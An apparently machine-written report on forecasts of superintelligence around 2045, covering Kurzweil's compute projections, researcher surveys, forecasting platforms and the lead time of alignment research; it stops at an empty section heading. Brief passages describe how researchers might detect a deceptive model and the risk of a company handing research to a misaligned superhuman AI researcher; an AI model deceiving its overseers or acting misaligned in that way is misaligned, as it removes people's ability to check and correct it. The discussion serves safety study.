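# Forecasts of superintelligence around 2045 and how much scientific groundwork can be done first

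## What is being forecast, and why the date matters for research

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, but researchers, AI companies and forecasters have predicted dates for its arrival, from 2027 to the second half of the century and beyond. The best-known date is 2045, the year the American inventor Ray Kurzweil chose for what he calls the Singularity. People who work on AI safety care about the date because it affects which research is worth starting. Many of them think that controlling such a system will take scientific knowledge that nobody has yet, and such knowledge takes years to produce.

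Arguments about the date easily go wrong, partly because people use it to refer to different events and partly because a single year poorly summarizes what most forecasters believe.

### Which event

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition in 2014: a superintelligence is an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He and Vincent Müller repeat it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the report of an older expert survey. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, defines the required margin over the best humans as twice the gap between them and the median professional. If the median professional scored 100 on some scale and the best human 150, a superintelligence would have to score 250. Most kinds of work have no such scale, so the rule clarifies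 the concept but is hard to use as a test. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010.

The large surveys of AI researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is a lower standard than superintelligence. Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", in the wording that the philosopher Toby Ord quotes in *Broad Timelines* (2026). A machine could meet that standard by being slightly better than a good worker at everything.

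Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning. Genewein and colleagues use it for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Others use it for a system at the level of top experts, and the AI Futures Project has mostly dropped the term in favour of narrower milestones. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it from the valley and plan for it, but they cannot tell exactly when they enter it. He adds that a piece in *Nature* has already argued that current systems qualify as AGI.

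Among the narrower milestones, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) matters most for what follows. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. An SAR needs to excel only at AI research, but it matters because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. That process could lead from an SAR to superintelligence within months, or it could stall.

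The same set of beliefs yields different dates for different events. At the turn of 2026 Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave even odds that an AI able to take over all of a company's programming would exist by mid-2032. His even-odds date for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Two people who shared all of Lifland's views could therefore name 2032 and 2035 without disagreeing. Forecasts of different events can also share a date. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has given 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work, a much smaller event than the Singularity that Kurzweil forecasts for the same year.

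### A timeline is a distribution

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date at which a stated milestone arrives. F(t) is the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t. The median is the date at which F reaches 50%. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates at which F reaches 10% and 90%, and the range between them is the 80% interval. The mode, or most likely year, is the year with the largest share of the probability.

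For AI, these numbers are far apart. The milestone cannot arrive earlier than today, but it could be decades or centuries away, so the distribution has a peak near the start and a long tail to the right. Ord's example is a forecast for AI that matches top experts, published by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project. Its most likely year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, but Ord thinks a sensible policymaker who heard this would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, which Ord considers a fairer summary than "four years". Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence itself is wider, running from 2027 to 2195 according to a commenter on Ord's essay.

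Newspapers have already confused a forecast's most likely year with its median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario in which AI research automates itself in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When the group released a new model in December 2025, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the old most likely year with the new model's central date and reported a postponement. Comparing medians shows a real but smaller postponement, with Kokotajlo's median for AGI moving from 2028 to the end of 2030.

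Part of the spread comes from assumptions that nobody can yet check. The AI Futures Model extrapolates the length of task that AI systems can complete, and one of its parameters controls whether each doubling of that length comes faster than the last. Changing that parameter alone can move the predicted date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Genewein and colleagues argue more generally that errors grow very fast when the underlying process is exponential or faster, so a median may be of little use to someone making a decision.

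Forecasts also depend on conditions, which forecasters have not always stated clearly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted that they had never been clear about whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. They chose to give dates that assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. In their November update, all the authors expect an SAR in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

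The rider can change a number a good deal. Let N stand for "no deliberate slowdown". Then

P(arrival by t) = P(arrival by t | N) × P(N) + P(arrival by t | not N) × P(not N).

Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives an SAR a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down. She also thinks a slowdown is 30% likely and is sure it would delay the SAR past 2027. Her overall probability is therefore 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, and she could truthfully report either figure as her forecast. Someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs the 60%, because the 42% already allows for a possible slowdown and so understates the risk of going without one. The 42% is more useful for planning a long research programme.

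### What the research is for

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Much alignment work is practical. Engineers train a model on examples of good conduct, attack it to find failures and monitor what it does. Scientific groundwork is the research that supplies the concepts, theory and measurement methods this practical work relies on.

A theory of what a trained network has learned would be groundwork of this sort. A neural network consists of billions of numbers that a training process adjusts until the outputs score well. Engineers can read every number, but no accepted theory lets them fully work out which facts, procedures or aims the network has picked up. Two networks can give identical answers on every test and still have learned different rules, and the difference may appear only in a situation that no test covered. Without a theory good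 enough to predict that behaviour in advance, engineers have to wait and see what the network does, which is unwise when the system is more capable than its makers.

Another piece of the groundwork would be a tested way to measure whether a model is deceptive. Asking the model is no use, since a deceptive one would give the reassuring answer. Researchers first have to agree on what distinguishes deception in a machine from plain error. Then they need models they have deliberately made deceptive, and honest models for comparison. They can try out a detector on both and count how often it misses a deceptive model and how often it flags an honest one. After that, they must show that the error rates still hold in a larger model whose deception arose without anyone planting it. Most of these steps depend on the result of the one before, so doubling the staff does not halve the time.

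Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, according to Reed's (2026) summary of his 80,000 Hours podcast interview. He allows that the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. He wants a slowdown and a much broader range of theoretical and empirical research.

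The deadline for such research may fall before superintelligence arrives. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the date of a capability from the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. If a company hands its research to a misaligned SAR, the SAR's date is arguably the relevant deadline, because the humans who might have used the groundwork are no longer involved. Ord chooses transformative AI as his threshold because he wants the date by which a plan must have produced results.

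### The argument for deciding now

People in AI safety usually make the case for urgency in pieces, and no standard text ties it to the year 2045. The closest thing with a year in it is a proposal of 2026 by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence to 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios, for its *First look* (2026), that a delay gives society "more time to solve the various problems that it represents". That reasoning starts from the time the problems need and moves the date to suit. The more common reasoning takes the date as it comes and asks what will fit. Reconstructed, it runs like this:

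1. Some scientific groundwork must exist before superintelligence arrives, if the arrival is to go well.
2. That groundwork has a long lead time, meaning the years from starting a research programme to having its results in use.
3. The arrival date is uncertain and may be near.
4. Effort is scarce: there are too few researchers and too little money to attempt everything.
5. Therefore the choice of what to attempt cannot wait.

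This report takes up premise 3 first because the origin of the 2045 date, the surveys and forecasting platforms, and the rival cases for a few years and for decades all bear on it. The premise says that the date is uncertain and that it may be near, and the urgency comes mostly from the second claim. Someone unsure whether superintelligence will come in 2080 or 2180 is uncertain but under no pressure. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Leo Szilard to distinguish not knowing the date from knowing that it is far off. In 1939 Szilard could warn the US government about nuclear weapons but could not have told it that the first would be ready in six years. This is a good reply to a sceptic who is confident that superintelligence is far off,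 but it does not show that the near years deserve much probability. Müller and Bostrom also note that AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made.

Premise 2 depends as much on the historical record as on theory, so it can be tested by looking at how long comparable research has taken. Ord lists foundational research, founding a field and finishing a PhD among the things that bring large benefits, but only after several years.

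The conclusion also depends on a further premise, that waiting reduces the chance of finishing in time. A programme that starts at date s with lead time L finishes in time with probability 1 − F(s + L). Delaying it by w years lowers that probability by F(s + L + w) − F(s + L), the chance that the milestone arrives between the two finishing dates. Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term puts 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A programme that would finish in January 2029 therefore has a 72% chance of being in time, which drops to 37% if it starts four years later. A programme that would finish in January 2033 would probably be late anyway, so the same delay lowers its chance by less, from 37% to 24%.

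Premises 2 and 3 are therefore in tension, because a nearer date makes the choice more pressing but the groundwork less likely to be finished. The argument is strongest when the groundwork would take about as long as the time until superintelligence probably arrives. How to divide effort among possible arrival dates is a separate problem.

Researchers who wait for better information may get it too late. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear until the events are upon us, and events in autumn 2026 suggest he is nearly right. After METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated how fast the AI company Anthropic was advancing, Lifland moved his median for an SAR from about 2030 to 2027. If his new date is correct, the warning came about a year ahead, too late to complete a five-year research programme.

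Premise 1 could be wrong in two ways. Ordinary engineering on each new model might be enough, without deeper theory. Or the groundwork might be necessary, but AI systems might do it themselves, late and very fast. Humans would then need to finish only the part that makes those systems trustworthy enough to be given the job. This second possibility depends on what can be left to AI systems.

Premise 4 leaves a choice between foundational research, nearer-term work on existing systems, and efforts to delay superintelligence. The conclusion makes that choice urgent but doesn't settle it, so a reader who accepts every premise could still decide that groundwork is the wrong thing to fund. Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, says a plan must not assume more time than that or fail if there turns out to be more.

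## Where the year 2045 comes from

The year 2045 comes from a calculation of how much computing power money will buy. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) projected that by the mid-2040s, the computers built in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined. He expects the Singularity then, which he describes as an upheaval in which people merge with their machines. He gives a separate, earlier date for AI overtaking unaided people.

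### The calculation

Kurzweil starts from the falling price of computation. He took 49 well-known calculating machines and computers from across the twentieth century and plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 bought on each, adjusted for inflation. This figure doubled every three years at the start of the century, every two years by the middle, and about every year by 2005. He projected both the exponential growth and the increase in its rate into the future.

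Next he needed the brain's capacity in calculations per second (cps), for which he had three estimates. The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the part of the retina that detects edges and movement, which makes about ten million detections a second. He estimated that a computer needs about 100 instructions to match each detection, or 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that patch of retina, which gives roughly 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. Lloyd Watts, who builds computer models of hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ cps. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so this also comes to about 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. The third estimate came from a simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. The simulation needed 10⁸ cps, so at the same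 rate per neuron a brain of 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵ cps.

Kurzweil rounded up to 10¹⁶ calculations per second to be cautious. That figure is for reproducing what each brain region does, and he thinks simulating every connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹. All three estimates scale up from regions used for seeing, hearing or moving, so they would be too low if the regions people use to plan and reason take much more computation to reproduce.

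Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) each make 10²⁶ cps for all of humanity. Kurzweil expected world spending on computation to rise from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| Purchases of $1,000 in a year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Computation added in a year | 10²⁶ cps | 10³⁵ cps |
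| All human brains | 10²⁶ cps | 10²⁶ cps |
| Ratio of new computers to brains | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |

The arithmetic is correct, and the figures in the first column are on the low side. If specialised chips and idle machines on the internet raised computation to 10²⁰ calculations per second (cps) per $1,000, 10²⁹ cps of new computation would already be added each year in the early 2030s. Kurzweil still doesn't date the Singularity to the early 2030s, because he thinks matching human intelligence does not profoundly expand it.

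The forecasting research group AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, found no reason for Kurzweil to set the threshold at a billion times the capacity of all human brains. It is unclear why life would remain more or less intact in the early 2030s, when machines would equal all of humanity. A billion makes more sense as an upper bound, the point by which something drastic should already have happened. With a threshold of a million, the same projection would have given about 2040. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares one year's new computers with all living brains, when he should count every computer in use. This matters less, because most computers last only a few years.

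### How fast the curve has to rise

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ cps takes 30 doublings. In Kurzweil's account, they all happen between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, or one every five or six months. A personal computer ran at a little over 10⁹ cps in 2005, so reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 takes about 56 doublings in 40 years, or one every eight and a half months on average. If the doubling time had stayed at the one year he gave for 2005, $1,000 would not buy 10²⁶ cps until about 2061. The 2045 date therefore depends on the trend continuing to accelerate for four decades.

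The date depends much less on the estimate of the brain's computing capacity than on the growth rate. Kurzweil calculates that the Singularity would come only about eight years later if that estimate were too low by a factor of 1,000, and about 21 years later if it were too low by a factor of a billion. He is right that steep exponential growth keeps these delays short, but it also means that an error in the growth rate would move the date much more.

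So it matters how he measured the rate. He chose the 49 machines, and another selection might curve upwards less neatly. In response, he cites a similar chart by Moravec, which also bends upwards but isn't independent, because the two sets of computers overlap. The choice of measure matters too. By his figures, the cost of a transistor cycle halved every 1.1 years, while processor speed doubled only every 1.8 years. He prefers computation per dollar because it includes every kind of improvement, from smaller transistors to better chip design. But when he compares the IBM computer he used as a student in 1967 with his personal computer of 2004, he gets a doubling time of 18.5 months. He says that accounting for better memory and software would shorten it. Without that adjustment, the same pace from 2005 would reach 10²⁶ cps per $1,000 in about 2092.

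A more familiar objection is that exponential trends run out, as rabbits in a new habitat run out of food. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, but argues that computing has kept growing by changing technologies, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional molecular computing to take over when chips reached their limits, some time before 2020. He also cites physical estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform 10⁴² calculations per second without getting hot. These estimates are a good reason to think computing has room to grow, but they don't show how quickly it will. The newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* objects that few trends keep the same intensity for twenty years, so his forecasts should get worse the further ahead he looks.

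Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have had mixed results so far. He expected a supercomputer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in November 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2025. The GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card that Nvidia launched that year at $999, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ calculations per second at standard precision, less than a hundredth of the forecast. Nvidia advertises about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ for the lower-precision arithmetic that AI programs can use, which is still less than a fifth of the forecast. Molecular computing has not replaced conventional chips either. The trend has continued, but without the acceleration that the 2045 forecast depends on.

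### Software, and the earlier date of 2029

Kurzweil calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient", since a computer as powerful as a brain also needs the right program. He expected hardware matching one brain to cost about $1,000 by around 2020, and he allowed roughly another decade for the software. From this he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge holds a conversation in text and tries to tell the machine from a person. In 2002 he had already bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that this would happen by 2029.

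He thought the software would come from studying the brain. Scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of brain scans were growing about as fast, and researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. He answered the objection that the brain is too complicated by pointing out that the human genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes, about half of which describes the brain. For example, the cerebellum repeats one wiring pattern billions of times, but the genome describes it only once. His answer is weakened by the fact that a short description can still be very hard to discover.

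Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing fast, but AI Impacts also found that he never measures this growth in years or compares it with the growth of hardware. His argument therefore doesn't guarantee that the hardware and the understanding will be ready together. In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves went further, arguing that each advance in understanding intelligence exposes more complexity, which makes the next advance harder. If so, faster scanners don't bring proportionally faster understanding.

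Kurzweil has kept both dates. According to the publisher's summary of his sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), AI will exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and become superintelligent during the 2030s, and by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold. He told the *Guardian* that summer that his estimate for human-level AI was, if anything, conservative. A 2025 Cato Institute review reports that he believes events are proving the earlier book right. But the description of 2045 has changed. In 2005 he justified the year by the amount of hardware that would be built in it, while the newer summary describes a millionfold gain in the intelligence of people whose brains are connected to AI.

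Kurzweil expected superintelligence about a decade before 2045, so it is a misreading to give 2045 as his date for it. This matters for research on controlling such systems, because on his timetable the results have to be ready in the 2030s at the latest. In 2005 he wrote that it was not yet feasible to devise a strategy that would guarantee that future AI embodies human values.

### Good, Vinge and the habit of predicting a few decades ahead

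The idea that machines might suddenly surpass people is much older than Kurzweil's book. The British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected recursive self-improvement to lead to what he called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, probably with vast artificial neural circuitry. That date proved wrong, but it was a separate judgement from his argument for the explosion, which covers only what happens after the first machine is built.

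Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote in 1993 that technology would make superhuman intelligence possible within thirty years. He based this mostly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he allowed for routes other than AI, such as closer links between people and computers or biological improvements to the brain. He knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. To keep his forecast from being postponed indefinitely, he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, as the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* also reports.

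Good and Vinge based their case on recursive self-improvement. Kurzweil also believes in it, but his calculation for 2045 has no separate term for it. If human-level AI sped up research as he expects, his premises would support an earlier date.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala later examined Vinge's worry about sliding dates in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 predictions about AI they used, which went back to the 1950s, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of these put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the prediction was made. Forecasters writing in 1960 and 2005 can't both be right about that, and the pattern suggests that many people choose a date soon enough to be interesting but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive just in time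 for their own old age, and found no sign of it. They reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but Katja Grace later traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet column, and they agreed with her.

The clustering is good evidence against trusting a typical prediction, though people who expect AI in 300 years may be less likely to publish a date. This evidence applies only partly to Kurzweil. In 2005, his date for human-level AI was 24 years away, within the range where predictions cluster, while the Singularity was 40 years away. But a forecaster with the habit that Armstrong and Sotala describe would by now have moved the date for human-level AI to the late 2040s. Kurzweil's date of 2029 has not changed for more than twenty years, so events can prove it wrong. Some later surveys of AI researchers produced medians in the 2040s, but these are not a check on his calculation,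 since the surveys asked for judgements about a different event.

His wider record is harder to assess because many of his predictions are vague. In 2010 he judged 86% of his own forecasts for 2009 correct or nearly correct. Volunteers whom Armstrong recruited to check forecasts from the same book rated fewer than half of them true. *Halfway to the Singularity* describes him as reluctant to admit misses and better at computing than at judging how society will adopt an invention.

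### How 2029 looks in late 2026

The 2029 date has held up better than the 2045 calculation. For the Turing test alone, it may even have been too late. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when the researchers told the model to adopt a persona. The bet with Kapor sets a stricter test, in which judges interview each candidate for two hours. Even a model that passed it would not have shown that it can do everything a person can.

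Professional forecasters now take 2029, Kurzweil's date for general human-level AI, seriously. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher is now two years earlier than Kurzweil's date, but around the start of 2026 his median for AI that matches top experts in every field was still about six years later. A superhuman AI researcher would support Kurzweil's forecast only if its ability in AI research quickly extended to all other fields.

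If human-level AI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil's reasoning will still have been only partly right. He correctly expected that abundant computation would matter enormously, and that people would be able to find the software once they had the computation. But AI companies found the software mostly by training large networks on huge amounts of text and other data, without waiting for neuroscientists to work out how the brain does it. They also bought far more hardware instead of waiting for $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a brain has. Human-level AI in 2029 would therefore be weak evidence for the price curve behind 2045.

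## What surveys, panels and forecasting platforms say

Kurzweil reached 2045 by extending a price curve. Surveys of AI researchers have also produced dates close to 2045, but the largest surveys are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a lower standard than superintelligence. When researchers are also asked how long it would take to get from HLMI to something like superintelligence, they typically answer about two decades.

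### Who answered, and what they expected

Müller and Bostrom ran the survey behind *Future progress in artificial intelligence* in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people, including participants at two conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most cited authors in the field, and 170 replied. They defined HLMI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. This is easier to meet than the AI Impacts standard of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of such a machine existing. The median answers were around 2040 to 2050 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

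Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The first two covered authors at NeurIPS and ICML, and the later two covered six venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption and estimate when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

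AI Impacts collected the answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2042.

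The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts alongside superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events. In June 2026 it published answers from April and May about AGI, which it defines as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an unconditional median later than 2050.

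Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast, and it combines the entries into a community median. For its question about the "first general AI system", a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, assemble a model car from instructions, and score highly on a large set of exam questions and on programming problems. In July 2026 the median forecast was October 2032.

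| Survey | Who answered | When | Event | Even chance by | Every occupation automatable by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 researchers and conference participants | 2012–13 | Machine does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040–2050 | – |
| AI Impacts | 352 published researchers | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts | 738 published researchers | June–August 2022 | HLMI | 2060 | 2164 |
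| AI Impacts | 2,778 published researchers | October 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts | 1,580 published researchers | December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the institute defines it | 2050, if before 2100 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, as the institute defines it | 2047, if before 2100 | – |
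| Metaculus | About 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | A system that passes the listed tests | October 2032 | – |

The ten-year gap between Metaculus and the latest AI Impacts survey doesn't measure disagreement, because the two groups answered different questions at different times. The Metaculus forecasters had seen another year and a half of progress, and a system could pass their tests while still being worse than people at many jobs, or more expensive. The survey's respondents are also researchers who know the technology but mostly don't practise forecasting, while Metaculus attracts people who forecast as a hobby and may have a particular interest in AI.

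AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly the same, so its own medians are easier to compare over time. The median forecast for human-level AI was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away by the end of 2024, whereas older forecasts tended to be postponed as their dates approached. Most of the change came in the fourteen months to October 2023, when the median date moved by 13 years, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT launched during those fourteen months and may have changed many minds at once. The larger sample in 2023 doesn't explain the jump, because Grace and colleagues found that the respondents added from four new venues held similar opinions to the rest.

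Of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted, 15% took part in 2023 and about 10% in 2024, so the respondents may not represent the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which Grace wrote in 2025, cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, with about 10% expected for invitation lists as long as this one. To reduce self-selection by people with strong views on AI risk, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and tended to expect HLMI sooner, so correcting for this would make the forecast date slightly earlier. Portfolio reports a larger gap in the sample: researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. These researchers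 see new systems first, but they also have money and reputations invested in fast progress. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers in general may be biased in the same direction, being more optimistic about their field than outsiders.

### The further step to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom asked how likely it was that a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 75%. AI Impacts asks a similar question about AI that is "vastly better than humans" at all professions. In both 2022 and 2023 the median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

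A straight line between 10% at two years and 60% at thirty years reaches 50% at about 24 years. Adding 24 years to the HLMI medians gives

2047 + 24 = 2071 for the 2023 survey, and

2042 + 24 = 2066 for the 2024 survey, if its respondents saw the gap in the same way.

The same method applied to Müller and Bostrom's answers gives a gap of 19 years and a date between about 2059 and 2069. Adding medians is only a rough way to combine two distributions. Both have long right tails, so a full calculation would put the median for superintelligence even later.

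The surveys also imply a probability for 2045 itself. Superintelligence arrives by then only if HLMI arrives in some earlier year t and the remaining step takes no more than 2045 − t years:

P(superintelligence by 2045) = Σ P(HLMI arrives in year t) × P(gap ≤ 2045 − t).

The combined 2023 forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047, which makes about 46% by 2045 if the probability grows evenly between those dates. If HLMI arrives before 2027, about twenty years remain for the further step, and there is roughly a 41% chance that this is enough time. This case therefore adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of both happening by 2045. Arrival between 2027 and 2031 adds about 3.5 points. Arrival between 2031 and 2045 is more likely but leaves less time, and it adds about 5, for a total of about 12%. This assumes that the gap is equally long whenever HLMI arrives,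 which may be wrong, since AI would probably be improving unusually fast in a world that reached HLMI by 2027.

These surveys therefore support a forecast of superintelligence in 2045 only if the gap is much shorter than the respondents expect. The latest median is 2042, so the further step to superintelligence would have to take three years, and the respondents' answers again imply about a 12% chance of that.

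The respondents may be wrong about the gap. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objected that 10% within two years makes no sense once HLMI exists. Such machines could also take over AI research, and a company could run many of them at once. The respondents' other answers fit his objection fairly well. AI Impacts described an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, but put only 20% on a dramatic rise in the pace of technology within two years of HLMI. The two questions use different periods and wording, so the answers don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that many respondents hadn't thought through what HLMI could do.

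Few surveys ask directly when superintelligence will arrive. The news site Cybernews did so in a poll of 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, which Playtech describes in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, which puts the median forecast at about 2029 to 2031. For superintelligence, 5.9% thought it already existed, 20.6% chose six to ten years and 12.7% chose more than 25 years. The poll is too small to compare with the AI Impacts surveys, and the respondents who thought superintelligence already existed seem to define it more loosely than Bostrom does.

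In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers also read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but respondents did not generally think that working on Russell's problem today was more valuable than working on other problems. They may have thought a problem two or more decades away could wait, though the survey didn't ask for reasons. If so, their view depends on their forecast dates and on how long the research would take.

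### Two wordings, 69 years apart

AI Impacts asks about human-level machines in two ways. Most respondents give dates for HLMI, which concerns every *task*. Others estimate when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for every occupation should be no later than the date for every task. In 2023 it was 69 years later (2116 against 2047), and in the 2024 survey it was still 56 years later.

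Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for occupations than for tasks. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, to 1,714 people for tasks and 774 for occupations, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the gap. The order of the questions may matter more. Before the occupation question, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". Also, only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

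Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a number of years or a probability. Half of them receive the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and estimate how many years each will take to reach. The other half receive periods such as 10, 20 and 40 years and estimate a probability for each. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023. The median respondent asked for years said HLMI would take 20 years to become 50% likely, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave it a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. After AI Impacts fitted curves to the answers, HLMI became 50% likely after 17 years for the first group and 34 for the second, so the same population would have put that date at either 2040 or 2057, depending on the question.

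The difference is even larger for full automation of labour. The median respondent who gave years estimated a 50% chance within 70 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities estimated a 10% chance within 50 years.

Psychologists call this a framing effect, and here it moves the date by decades. An effect this large suggests that most of these researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked. AI Impacts also tried a less direct method. It asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own specialities had covered during their careers, and extrapolated. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far below the 93 years for occupations. This is some reason to take the task answers more seriously, although a speciality can reach human level well before machines can do everything.

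### How thousands of answers become one year

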